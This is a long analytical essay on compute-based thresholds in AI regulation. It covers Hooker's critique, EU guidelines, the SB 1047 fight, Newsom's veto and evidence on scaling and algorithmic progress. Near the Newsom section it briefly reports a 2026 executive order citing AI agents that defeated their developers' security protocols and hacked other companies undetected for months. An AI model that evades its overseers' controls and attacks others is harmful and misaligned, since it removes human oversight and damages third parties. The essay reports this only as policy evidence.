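### Where the hypothesis enters the rule

When Hooker wrote, no deployed model had reached the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, and only a handful were expected to reach the EU's 10^25. The order's threshold therefore could not have been a response to harm from existing models. Hooker infers that it rests on a "belief that future levels of compute will introduce unforeseen new risks" and classifies it as precautionary policy.

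The law's threshold relies on the scaling hypothesis. Anyone who expects new dangers just above 10^26 has to assume that more compute will keep producing new abilities, that some of these will be dangerous, and that the dangerous ones will arrive within the next factor of ten or so, rather than five factors of ten later or never. Hooker accepts that scale makes certain known problems worse. Larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to memorize and leak private data. But researchers found those effects in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, so a legislator worried about them would have set the threshold much lower.

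The executive order's separate limit for biology was an early test of a compute threshold against real models. By mid-2024, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had been trained with six times the limit of 10^23 operations, and many other models were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker saw no sign that they were riskier than their predecessors, though neither Hooker nor the government had offered a measurement of the risk. The limit was also easy to avoid, since it applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences. Galactica-120B, a general science model, could work with such sequences but would probably not have been covered.

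Defenders can keep a first filter of the kind Heim and Koessler propose without accepting most of the scaling hypothesis. If a model trained with 10^27 operations could do nothing that a 10^26 model could not, the hypothesis would be false, but a government that had asked for reports on both models would have lost little. The filter could fail even if the hypothesis is true, for example if a small company found a much better method and kept it secret.

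The weaker claim does not justify any particular number, though. It supports starting with the largest models, and which models are largest changes every year. Hooker's complaint about a "hard-coded" threshold therefore has some force, even if it overstates how rigid the American texts were. The executive order told the secretary of commerce to revise its figures, and SB 1047 provided for new ones from 2027. Hooker argues that policy is hard to change once it exists, and that the first numbers chosen influence other countries. The essay quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on the "signaling power" of the order's values, which Hooker thinks probably influenced the EU.

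### Present harms

Hooker objects to this scrutiny partly because governments have few people who understand AI. If those people spend their time on models that do not exist yet, they have less time for models that millions of people already use. Cohere makes the same complaint about companies, whose safety teams would have to put "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks" ahead of bias and misinformation.

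Transformer, defending thresholds that October, agreed that they are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery, and said those problems need other rules. The executive order addressed some present harms in separate sections on discrimination, privacy and workers. Whether work on thresholds crowds out work on present harms depends on whether the same people do both, and neither Hooker nor Cohere gives evidence on that.

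They argue more broadly that much of what makes a model harmful is not reflected in its training compute. If two developers use the same amount of compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, the law treats the two models alike. A user can give a finished model whole books, including sensitive biological material, without adding to its training compute. Many products also chain several models together or connect one to outside tools, so the risk depends on the whole system. Cohere compares the threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage without considering whether the power runs a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

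Electrical codes impose stricter rules above certain voltages, alongside rules about wiring and use. Defenders of the threshold want compute to play a similar role. Testing would then distinguish well-trained models from carelessly trained ones, provided both were large enough to be tested.

### Which operations to count

Using compute as a proxy still requires deciding which operations to count, and Hooker found that existing laws don't address most of the hard cases. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues proposed answers to many of them. For 23 models with enough published detail, they also compared estimates from chip records with estimates from the parameter formula. The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which hardly matters when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

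Some of the puzzles about counting operations are easier than they look. A mixture of experts is a model made of many subnetworks, and each token passes through only a few of them. Hooker recommends counting the operations spent on all the experts, while Erben and colleagues would count only the parameters active for each token. For experts that train together, the two rules give the same total, because every expert processes some of the tokens and both rules count those operations.

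Compute is harder to count when a developer combines models that were trained separately. Suppose a company combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture of experts. Their total training compute is 10^26 operations, the executive order's threshold, but the largest single model used only a tenth of that. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model, since combining models mostly pools abilities they already have. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

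Compute counts differ most when a model generates its own training material. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, learned entirely by playing against itself. Its search for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. A developer who counted only the training step would report a total several hundred times too small. Erben and colleagues would include the search because the resulting positions were useful mainly to that program at that stage of its learning. They would exclude text that one model writes and any other model could learn from, because it resembles an ordinary dataset.

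The European Commission (2025) took a broader view in guidelines published that July, which include an annex on training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data along with that used for pretraining and fine-tuning. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), adds that the total for a distilled or compressed model includes the original model's compute as well as its own.

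Hooker had also asked how anyone could count training compute when companies release models between training stages and others continue the work. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a partial answer. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Within about a year, then, Hooker got much of the guidance she had asked for in Europe.

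How to count low-precision arithmetic remains in dispute. The executive order counted integer and floating-point operations alike. Hooker says this makes no sense, because less precise numbers usually produce a weaker model for the same number of operations. Erben and colleagues answer that at equal counts a model trained in 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit numbers. That comparison covers ordinary practice but not extreme cases, such as networks with one-bit weights. For these, they estimate that the 6 in the usual formula could fall to about 0.16, though they base this on energy use, not a count of operations.

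### A threshold that moves

Hooker wants regulators to stop relying on compute alone and on a fixed threshold. Under her main proposal, they would rank models each year on an index of several measures and examine roughly the top 5 to 10 percent. The index could include compute, general performance, and tests for the dangers that most concern the government, such as biological weapons. Regulators would compare each model with others of its kind, so protein models would not be ranked against chatbots.

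Some thresholds in other fields adjust automatically. The United States updates the dollar limit for exempt consumer loans every year according to a price index, and the EU defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. Hooker argues that fixed limits suit quantities with a stable, bell-shaped distribution, such as babies' birth weights, and that compute's distribution is neither. The point about stability is persuasive, but the one about shape is less so, because Hooker's examples of successful fixed limits include blood alcohol for drivers, and most drivers have none. Cohere better explains why fixed limits work, noting that researchers have established how the measured quantity relates to the harm.

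Cohere's recommendations are close to Hooker's. The company suggests thresholds based on the upper percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks, further criteria such as how a model is used and how many people it may affect, and industry-wide standards for counting operations. It also grants that compute thresholds are not "entirely without merit" and presents some of these criteria as complements to such thresholds.

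A percentile would guarantee regulators some current models to examine every year, which Hooker values as a way to build expertise. But the number of models covered would depend on which ones are counted. The top 5 to 10 percent of 2,000 releases is 100 to 200 models, more than a small agency could study in depth, while the top 5 to 10 percent of 100 notable models is 5 to 10. Somebody would have to score every model counted to produce the ranking, which again raises Transformer's objection about the cost to start-ups, at least for tests that need specialists. A company also could not know before training whether it would be covered, because its rank would depend on its rivals and on the finished model, so a percentile cannot trigger precautions during training.

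Erben and colleagues considered a moving line that avoids part of this problem, set at a tenth of the largest known training run. They saw three drawbacks: developers would find it hard to plan, a leading company could shift everyone's obligations by choosing what to disclose, and, most seriously, the line might miss models that reached the same capabilities with less compute through algorithmic progress. They preferred continuing assessment by an expert body, with a formal review about twice a year, and recommended raising the EU's line to 10^26 for the time being. Their forecasts show why some adjustment is necessary. For dates up to August 2026, their estimates of how many models would exceed 10^25 operations ran from 25 to 2,007. They also discussed combining many benchmark scores into one by principal component analysis, a statistical method that extracts what the scores have in common.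 Hooker's risk index could work similarly.

### What the defenders conceded

Erben and colleagues also answered Hooker's essay objection by objection. They accept that small models will come to match older large ones, but reply that the Commission can still designate a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk. That is a good answer for the EU, but it does not apply to the American texts, because the executive order's interim test relied on compute alone and California's legislators had removed the performance clause from SB 1047 by June 2024. Transformer favored restoring something like that clause, calling the idea "a bit of a fudge" but a necessary one in an industry that moves so fast.

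Defenders of the 10^26 threshold have largely stopped disputing that it lacks a justification. Erben and colleagues agree that governments should give reasons for their numbers, and they propose that a threshold should cover about as many leading models as a regulator can handle. That may be a sound way to choose a number, but it is based on the regulator's capacity rather than on where danger begins, so Hooker's objection that nobody had identified a point at which risk changes still stands.

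Their reply about data quality is weaker. They say that regulators should adjust the threshold to allow for better data. Better data lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so regulators would have to lower the threshold. Yet the same study recommends raising it and treats lowering it as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models. Hooker is right that a compute threshold misses improvements from better data, and the defenders rely on other powers to catch them.

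The threshold's defenders are least convincing on compute used after training. Hooker warned that extra compute at the time of use could change a model's risks without adding to its training total. Transformer acknowledged the problem in October 2024, after OpenAI released o1, a model that uses more compute to reason before it answers. It suggested that regulators might count reinforcement learning or inference compute too. Erben and colleagues argue that inference compute is a matter for whoever uses the model, so a threshold meant for developers should not cover it. That makes sense for a model that other companies download and run, but less so for o1, which OpenAI ran on its own service.

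## The case that the number was arbitrary and the danger speculative

Hooker wanted regulators to measure danger better. Many of the founders, investors and companies who attacked the 10^26 line in public wanted no rule for AI models at all, and they mixed complaints about the number with complaints about the reason for having one. They often called the threshold "arbitrary", a word that carried at least four meanings:

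- nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 operations and not at some other count;
- nobody could show it for any count, because risk does not change at a particular amount of compute;
- compute is the wrong thing to measure, whatever the figure;
- the danger that the rule was meant to catch does not exist, or nobody has shown that it does.

The same person often meant several of these at once.

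### The first reactions, October and November 2023

Soon after Biden signed the executive order, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, objected to "arbitrary limits". Suhail Doshi, who founded the AI image company Playground, said that a phone would one day hold that much compute. Because hardware improves, any fixed number of operations will eventually become ordinary.

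An iPhone 14 can perform about 15.8 trillion operations a second, so it would need some 200,000 years to perform 10^26. If phones doubled in speed every two years, one could perform that many within a year by about 2058. The executive order that set the threshold required the secretary of commerce to update it regularly, and the order lasted less than 15 months.

Other critics cared less about the figure. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, worried that the order was a step toward regulating computing power itself. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the order could put AI in "a regulatory cage" and compared its catastrophic scenarios to dystopian science fiction. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, mainly feared how later officials would build on it.

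Critics also charged that the rules would entrench large firms, which can afford lawyers and paperwork. This criticism doesn't fit the order well, because its general reporting duty applied only to companies that could afford a training run costing roughly $100 million. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are skeptical of claims about catastrophic AI, were not very worried about the order's effect on openness, noting that the threshold was well above the compute used by any open-source project so far.

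### The number in the fight over SB 1047

The complaints returned in 2024 with much more force, because California's legislators went beyond the order's reporting rules and proposed audits, fines and a shutdown requirement. Some opponents objected to provisions that the bill did not contain. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* separates the real disagreement, over whether to regulate models or their uses, from opponents' false claims about issues such as perjury and the scope of the "kill switch".

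The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the fullest case against the number. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, compared training compute to the steel in a car. The amount of steel separates a sedan from a truck but is a poor guide to what either can do. Midha called any fixed count "completely flawed" and argued that better methods would soon let models trained with far fewer operations match a 10^26 model of 2024. As a result, he argued, the threshold would come to cover many more models and hurt small developers.

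The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Better methods let capable models be trained with less compute, so more of them fall below a fixed threshold. Bigger budgets and cheaper chips push more models above it, but by the time Midha spoke, legislators had added the $100 million condition, which offsets the effect of cheaper chips. The argument would have worked against the performance clause in the April draft, but legislators had just dropped that clause.

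Midha's interviewer, also from the firm, described the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second" and claimed that under the bill's terms a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat. This confuses speed with the total number of operations. A G4 performed about a billion operations a second, so it would have taken about three billion years to reach 10^26.

Governments have let a numerical limit on computing become outdated before. In the 1990s the United States required export licenses for computers above a certain speed, and in a letter to Wiener on August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that those limits would now catch smartphones. However, the limits applied to speed rather than total computation, and the precedent is a better argument for a duty to update the number than for having no number.

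The rest of the letter's section on thresholds is weaker. The firm called the $100 million condition largely meaningless because many AI start-ups, including several it had funded, had raised more than that, but money raised is not the cost of a training run. The remark does explain why the two sides talked past each other about start-ups. When Wiener promised that the bill exempted start-ups, he meant companies that could not spend $100 million on one model, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in some that soon might.

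The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But the 3 × 10^25 figure came from the bill's rule on fine-tuning, which applied only to someone who fine-tuned a model that was already covered. Nobody had yet released a model above 10^26, so the bill covered none of the three. The letter's growth rate is better evidence that models would soon reach the threshold. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a developer that trains a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B will train one at 10^26 about eight months later.

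Several think tanks objected in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) that a company that trained a model just above the cost threshold would remain regulated indefinitely, while a competitor could train a similar model six months later, at lower prices, and avoid regulation. They called this "nonsensical". The defect is real but narrow. If the price of compute halves every two years, it falls by about 16% in six months, so only runs that cost between $100 million and about $119 million could fall below the threshold in that time. The signatories also worried that state officials would pry into companies' accounts to check that they were not training covered models.

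Other opponents objected to the alternatives to a fixed number. In May 2024 an industry coalition, in a letter published by the software trade group SIIA (2024), cited the early draft's test for models that "perform similarly" as an example of vague and impractical drafting. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill gave a state agency "unchecked discretion" to change the figure after 2027. In a newsletter letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng described the agency's small board as a great target for lobbying. Each objection has some merit, and different organizations raised them. But a legislator who accepted them all, along with the complaint that a fixed number would become outdated, would have had no way to define a covered model.

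Wiener defended the figure most directly in his reply to Y Combinator. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the incubator and about 140 start-ups had called the threshold "problematic" because specific metrics could quickly become arbitrary as the technology changed. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called this concern understandable but said the number was a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. Developers had tested the models then on the market, none of which had reached 10^26, for highly hazardous capabilities.

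That is a good answer for models below the threshold, but it doesn't account for the models above it, where the bill placed its duties.

### Law for uses, not models

Ng's main objection would apply to a threshold of any size. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) he distinguished a technology, which people can use in many ways, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. Ng argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, which would eliminate blenders as well as bombs. He credited Narayanan and Kapoor with the underlying principle that safety is a property of applications, not of models.

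Andreessen Horowitz took the principle furthest. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and strong enforcement against people who misuse models. The firm pointed out in its letter that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. Y Combinator, in a letter quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, placed responsibility "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them".

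For most harms, the case for regulating applications rather than models is strong. An official who examines an AI system for screening job applicants can measure whether it discriminates, while an official who examines the underlying general model has to imagine every possible use. A developer could not promise that its model was safe either because, as Ng noted, nobody knew how to stop people from removing an open model's safety training or tricking closed models into harmful answers.

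That last fact also supports the other side. If safeguards fail so easily, then once a model able to help with a biological weapon is widely available, the government can only punish people who misuse it. Punishment comes after the attack and does little to deter someone who expects to die in it or lives beyond the reach of American courts. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a government that restricts uses but not development cannot enforce the restrictions on users, "let alone on the systems themselves".

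In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, the California Democrats Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo (2024), both members of the U.S. House, proposed federal control of the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They added that a California law could not stop someone from publishing a modified model in another state. Their proposal is probably the best of the alternatives that opponents suggested, but it does not follow Ng's principle, because a control on laboratory equipment restricts a general-purpose tool based on what a few buyers might do with it. Anyone who accepts such a control must then decide which other tools to restrict. The proposal also does not help against cyberattacks, which need no special equipment.

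Several of the best-known opponents objected mainly to the bill's effect on open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) because nobody would build a product on a model that its original developer might have to shut down. Lofgren (2024) made the same argument in an earlier letter to Wiener. Wiener answered that the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession, and the final text defines a full shutdown that way.

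The worry about liability is harder to dismiss, and the threshold did not ease it. A small company that builds on a free model from Meta owes no duties under the bill, but it loses the model if Meta decides that publishing is too risky. The successor to Llama 3.1 405B could easily have crossed the threshold. Meta made broader complaints in its letters. In one, quoted in Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), the company predicted that the bill would deter innovation. In another, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, it told Wiener that lawmakers "fundamentally misunderstand" the technology.

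### Whether there was a danger to measure

Midha thought models were highly unlikely to "go rogue" and produce weapons of mass destruction. He described them as neutral tools, no different from databases, that let attackers work faster with familiar methods such as fraudulent emails and deepfakes. He considered safety concerns largely science fiction and a distraction from security.

More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, citing risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, endorsed their letter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* quotes him attributing this to inexperience, naïveté about the difficulty of the next steps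 and wild overestimates of their employers' lead. If LeCun was right, 10^26 was too low, as was any other threshold a legislator might have chosen that year.

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a more careful argument when she wrote to Wiener on August 7. She said there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models and plenty of evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She added that the bill relied on standards and tests that did not yet exist, so developers could not reliably determine whether their models could cause a critical harm. Her claim that the danger was unproven was largely correct in August 2024.

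Lofgren and Eshoo overreached on one point in the letter they sent twelve days later, writing that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities in language models. The research they cited disputes only that abilities appear suddenly. A model that improves smoothly at designing a pathogen still ends up able to design one. Smooth improvement is a reason to doubt, as Hooker does, that any particular count of operations marks the start of danger, but not a reason to doubt the danger itself.

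Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that the bill addressed "very tangible" risks, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid, rather than "Terminator" risks. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical and biological weapons as potential threats from their models, and he cited an expert who had seen models go from useless to "quite good" within a year. His contrast with "Terminator" was a little too neat, because the California Legislature also listed as a critical harm mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them.

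Senator Scott Wiener agreed with the bill's critics that existing models were harmless, and in his letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz he used this to justify exempting them. The two sides disagreed about whether a government may act on a forecast. Lofgren wanted demonstrated harm or at least reliable tests first. Wiener replied that legislators who wait for standards to become completely clear will never legislate. Hinton made a similar argument in a statement of support published by Wiener's office. He recalled that 40 years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would come, and asked for legislation "with real teeth". He did not mention compute. Yoshua Bengio, with Hinton one of the field's two most cited researchers, also backed the bill.

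### Newsom's veto

Newsom wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the key question was whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on "the system's actual risks". He objected to what the bill measured. He never mentioned 10^26 or $100 million, and he did not suggest that he would have signed the bill with a different figure.

Newsom's best-known argument was that the bill would cover too few models, nearly the opposite of the industry's complaint, voiced by Andreessen Horowitz, that it would cover too many. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He had a point, since the executive order had set a separate, much lower threshold for models trained on biological data and the bill had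 not. But this is an argument for a broader bill, perhaps with such a threshold or with the performance clause that legislators had removed in June, and most of the bill's opponents would have fought that harder.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. His criteria are sensible for software that helps decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed, but they would miss the harms that SB 1047 listed, because a person who wants help with a pathogen can ask a general chatbot in an ordinary setting.

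Newsom also rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The complaint was fair, because nobody had published an analysis that connected amounts of compute to particular dangerous abilities. Yet he offered no evidence about smaller models either, and his claim that they "may emerge" as dangerous was the same kind of forecast as the bill's.

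Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve." Of the four complaints about arbitrariness, he made the one about the wrong quantity and rejected the one about danger. He also asked for the evidence that the first two complaints say is missing. He did not explain in his message how the state would choose which models to evaluate for their actual risks. SB 1047 would have selected models by compute and cost, then required their developers to assess the risks. Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

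Two years later Newsom had evidence of another kind. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which he signed on September 18, 2026, cites several apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products. It also cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Newsom asked state officials for recommendations on outside inspectors in AI laboratories, a wider duty to report incidents, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) observed in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

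These incidents badly weaken the claim that the danger was science fiction. They may also weaken the principle that law should punish users. The order attributes the hacking to the agents and does not state whether anyone had instructed them, and if nobody had, there was no malicious user to punish. The incidents do not show that 10^26 was the right threshold, because the order does not give the training compute of the models involved, and it describes attempts at biological weapons, not successes.

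### What another number could have fixed

Some of the objections were about drafting, and legislators could have met them. The bill included a duty to revise the figure, which answers Doshi and Y Combinator. Legislators could have removed the six-month anomaly the think tanks described by ending the duties attached to older models once newer ones of similar ability fell outside the law. A higher threshold would have spared the best-funded start-ups for another year or two.

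No threshold figure could have satisfied Ng, LeCun or Midha. Ng would have opposed 10^30 FLOP on the same grounds, and LeCun and Midha saw no near-term danger that a threshold could identify. Meeting Newsom's objection would have required a different measure, or a second one alongside compute. Only a threshold above every model that a company might want to release openly would have met Li's objection.

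Legislators kept softening the threshold as the bill moved through the legislature, which gives a rough test of how much the number mattered to the bill's opponents. They added the $100 million condition, then a similar one for fine-tuning. Anthropic, which had at first opposed the bill, concluded after a round of amendments that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though those amendments dealt with much besides the threshold. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that the bill had greatly improved but still opposed what they called its underlying construct. Wiener wrote on July 1 that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had offered a realistic alternative. In its long reply a month later, Andreessen Horowitz proposed no other threshold.

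Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to propose a better threshold, so that silence is consistent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, could make sense of many technology leaders' opposition only by supposing that they saw the bill as cover for something larger and feared that any legal recognition of catastrophic risk would lead to far heavier rules. On that view, the contents of the bill hardly matter. Aaronson replied that the same argument would count against any regulation of AI.

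## Does training compute predict what a model can do?

Newsom had asked for an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading, and in 2024 neither side had one. Hooker listed small models that did better than large ones, while the threshold's defenders pointed out that each year's leading models had used the most compute. Much better evidence was available by December 2026, some of it from the AI companies. More training compute quite reliably produces a better model when developers use the same methods at about the same time. Comparisons of compute between companies, or between models trained three years apart, can mislead by a factor of ten or more, as they did in 2026 for some of the most capable models.

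### What the scaling laws predict

In its simplest form, a scaling law for a language model is

loss ≈ L₀ + *a* × C^(−*b*)

Here C is training compute, and L₀ is the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers choose *a* and *b* to fit the results of training runs. In a 2020 paper from OpenAI, Jared Kaplan and colleagues left out L₀ and found *b* to be about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The loss falls slowly but steadily, so a developer can train a few small models, fit the curve, and forecast the loss of a large model before paying for it.

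Forecasting abilities is harder than forecasting loss, because loss is an average. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens in the test text. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns a rare and dangerous branch of chemistry. A model whose probability for those tokens rose from 10% to 90% would have learned a great deal of chemistry, but its average loss would fall by only about 0.0002, too little to notice on the loss curve.

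Loss has also stopped following the old curve. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. With Kaplan's 2020 exponent, a fall that large would take about 50 times more compute every year. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the exponent comes from older models and a different kind of text, but training budgets have grown only about fourfold a year. Most of the acceleration therefore probably came from better methods and data. OpenAI plotted its losses against time. A plot against training compute would settle a good part of this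 dispute, and Raschka would "love to see the same plot with training FLOPs".

### What 10^26 was worth three years later

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI produced the estimate of algorithmic progress that most people cite. They found in a 2024 paper that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of almost three each year.

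Biden signed the executive order at the end of October 2023, 37 months before December 2026. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it would halve about 4.6 times in that period, falling by a factor of about 25. A run of 10^26 operations in December 2026 would then achieve what 2.5 × 10^27 operations would have achieved with the methods of October 2023. A developer who only wanted to match a 10^26 model from 2023 would need about 4 × 10^24 operations, which would cost roughly $4 million at the prices Clark used.

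The example assumes quite a lot:

- The old rate continued. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, notes that Ho's data ran from 2012 to 2023.
- The rate itself is right. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, and over 37 months that range gives anything from 6 to 170 times.
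- Pretraining is all that matters. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, where much of the later progress happened.
- Every developer has the same methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho called a similar assumption in one of his own papers "clearly false" and reported a critic's argument that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.
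- A better method helps a small run as much as a large one.

The last assumption matters most for a threshold, and it may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of these gains. Ho's figures implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. The team tested the period's important inventions on small models and found that together they explained less than a factor of ten. Inventions the team knew only from the literature added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the improvement unexplained.

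*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found much of the gain in training efficiency by varying the size of training runs. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more at larger scale. If so, methods improved by about 2.1 times a year largely because compute budgets were growing by 4.1 times a year.

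If that is right, a company with a small budget cannot get the full factor of 25, and large runs keep more of their advantage than the worked example implies. But the experiments stayed below about 10^18 operations, and applying the result to modern models requires extrapolating across another five powers of ten. The team also did not include improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for much of the real progress.

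Other recent estimates differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task takes skilled humans when a model can complete it with a 50% success rate. It estimates how much of the growth in time horizons came from extra compute and attributes the rest to better methods. MIRI used the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. Ho's February 2026 review gives a best guess, with an 80% range, for training as a whole.

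| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Implied factor over 37 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods | 2.1× | 10× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 25× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizons, including later training | 3.5× (range 1.9–37×) | 49× |
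| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, best guess | 10× (range 2–50×) | 1,200× |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level others had reached | 16–60× | 5,200–300,000× |

The last column extends each yearly rate over 37 months, which gives an implausible result in the bottom row. At 60 times a year, a copy of a 10^26 FLOP model from October 2023 would cost about $350 to train. A rate that high can hold for a year or two at some levels of capability, but is unlikely to hold for three years at the frontier.

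All of the estimates show capability at a fixed amount of training compute rising over time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, and it does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From that comparison, Ho estimates that training efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rise in capability at about 0.3 units a year on its own scale, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. Even at the slowest rate in the table, 10^26 operations in December 2026 were equivalent to about four times as many when Biden signed the order.

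### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

Training after the pretraining stage used little compute until around September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Tripling the small amount of compute used in this later stage then improved models at least as much as tripling the large amount used in pretraining.

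The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times more compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pretraining if the trend had continued. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

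In an illustration by Epoch AI that uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million for later training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of later training could give the same overall performance after only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total cost to about a ninth. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

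OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and the result would presumably have been better still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time, because rivals were ahead in coding, and didn't have enough good training tasks or enough compute for the experiments. So GPT-5 shows that for about a year the cheapest improvements came from something other than more training compute, not that more compute had stopped helping.

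Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to start growing again. By one estimate, compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of the pretraining budget would match the whole budget after eight months. From then on, tripling it would take about as much compute as tripling everything else. The argument is sound, but it assumes that methods stay the same in the meantime.

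### Inference, distillation and decentralised training

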